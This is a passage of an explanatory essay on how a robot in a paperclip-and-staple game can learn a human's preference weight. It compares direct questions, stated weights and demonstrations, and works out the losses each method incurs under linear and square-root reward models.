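The simplest solution would be for the robot to ask her. If she could choose the robot's output herself, two questions would always be enough for it to do as well as a robot that knows θ. It could ask whether she prefers 90 paperclips or 50 of each and, if she prefers 50 of each, whether she would rather have 90 staples. Teaching already comes within 0.01 of that performance, because her three demonstrations work much like answers to these questions.

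The robot could also ask the human for θ, but she would have to state it accurately. Suppose the weight she states is too high or too low by *b*, and the robot takes it at face value. The robot then makes the wrong thing whenever the error moves the weight across 4/9 or 5/9, and the average loss is 90*b*² for errors of up to 1/9. A greedy demonstration has an average loss of 0.28, so stating a weight is better only if the error is below about 5.6 percentage points, and it is better than teaching only if the error is below about 0.8 points. It seems unlikely that many people could say how much they care about paperclips that precisely.

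People may find it easier to compare small quantities. With a linear reward, the human prefers four paperclips to five staples exactly when θ is above 5/9, and five paperclips to four staples exactly when θ is above 4/9. These two answers also give the robot all the information it needs.

However, if value grows with the square root of each quantity, honest answers can mislead the robot more than a demonstration does. Suppose a human with θ = 0.7 states her weight correctly. A robot that assumes linear rewards makes 90 paperclips, worth 6.64 to her, when 50 paperclips and 50 staples would have been worth 7.07. The robot makes the wrong thing for 38% of values of θ if the human states her weight, about 43% if she answers the two small comparisons, and 8% if it copies a greedy demonstration. The questions about 90 paperclips, 90 staples and 50 of each avoid this problem because the robot can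 act on the answers without inferring a weight, but they work only when there are few enough possible outputs to ask about.

If she sometimes makes mistakes, having her compare the robot's outputs could also let it estimate β and θ separately. Under the softmax model, the log odds of her choosing 90 paperclips over 50 of each are β(90θ − 50), and the log odds of her choosing 90 staples over 50 of each are β(40 − 90θ). These add up to −10β for any θ, so the robot could estimate β, and then θ, by asking both questions many times, provided she didn't give the same answer every time. It can't do this by watching her choose among the three demonstrations, however often she does it.

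Words can also fail when two people don't perceive the same things. *Show or Tell?* tested this with a cooperative teaching game and found that differences in perception did more harm when the teacher used language than when the teacher gave demonstrations. But demonstrations were less likely to convey nuanced information. A trade-off weight is nuanced, and a choice among three demonstrations can express it only crudely.

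A robot could combine the two methods by watching first and asking only when the answer might change what it makes. In the original game, after a greedy human has made two paperclips, asking whether she would prefer 50 of each to 90 paperclips gains 0.28 on average. That is about half the value of a typical item, so the question might not be worth the interruption. If the robot can make 70 of each, the same kind of question gains 4.44. This is slightly more than a greedy human and a literal robot would gain by reaching the better equilibrium, and asking doesn't require either of them to accept a loss first.
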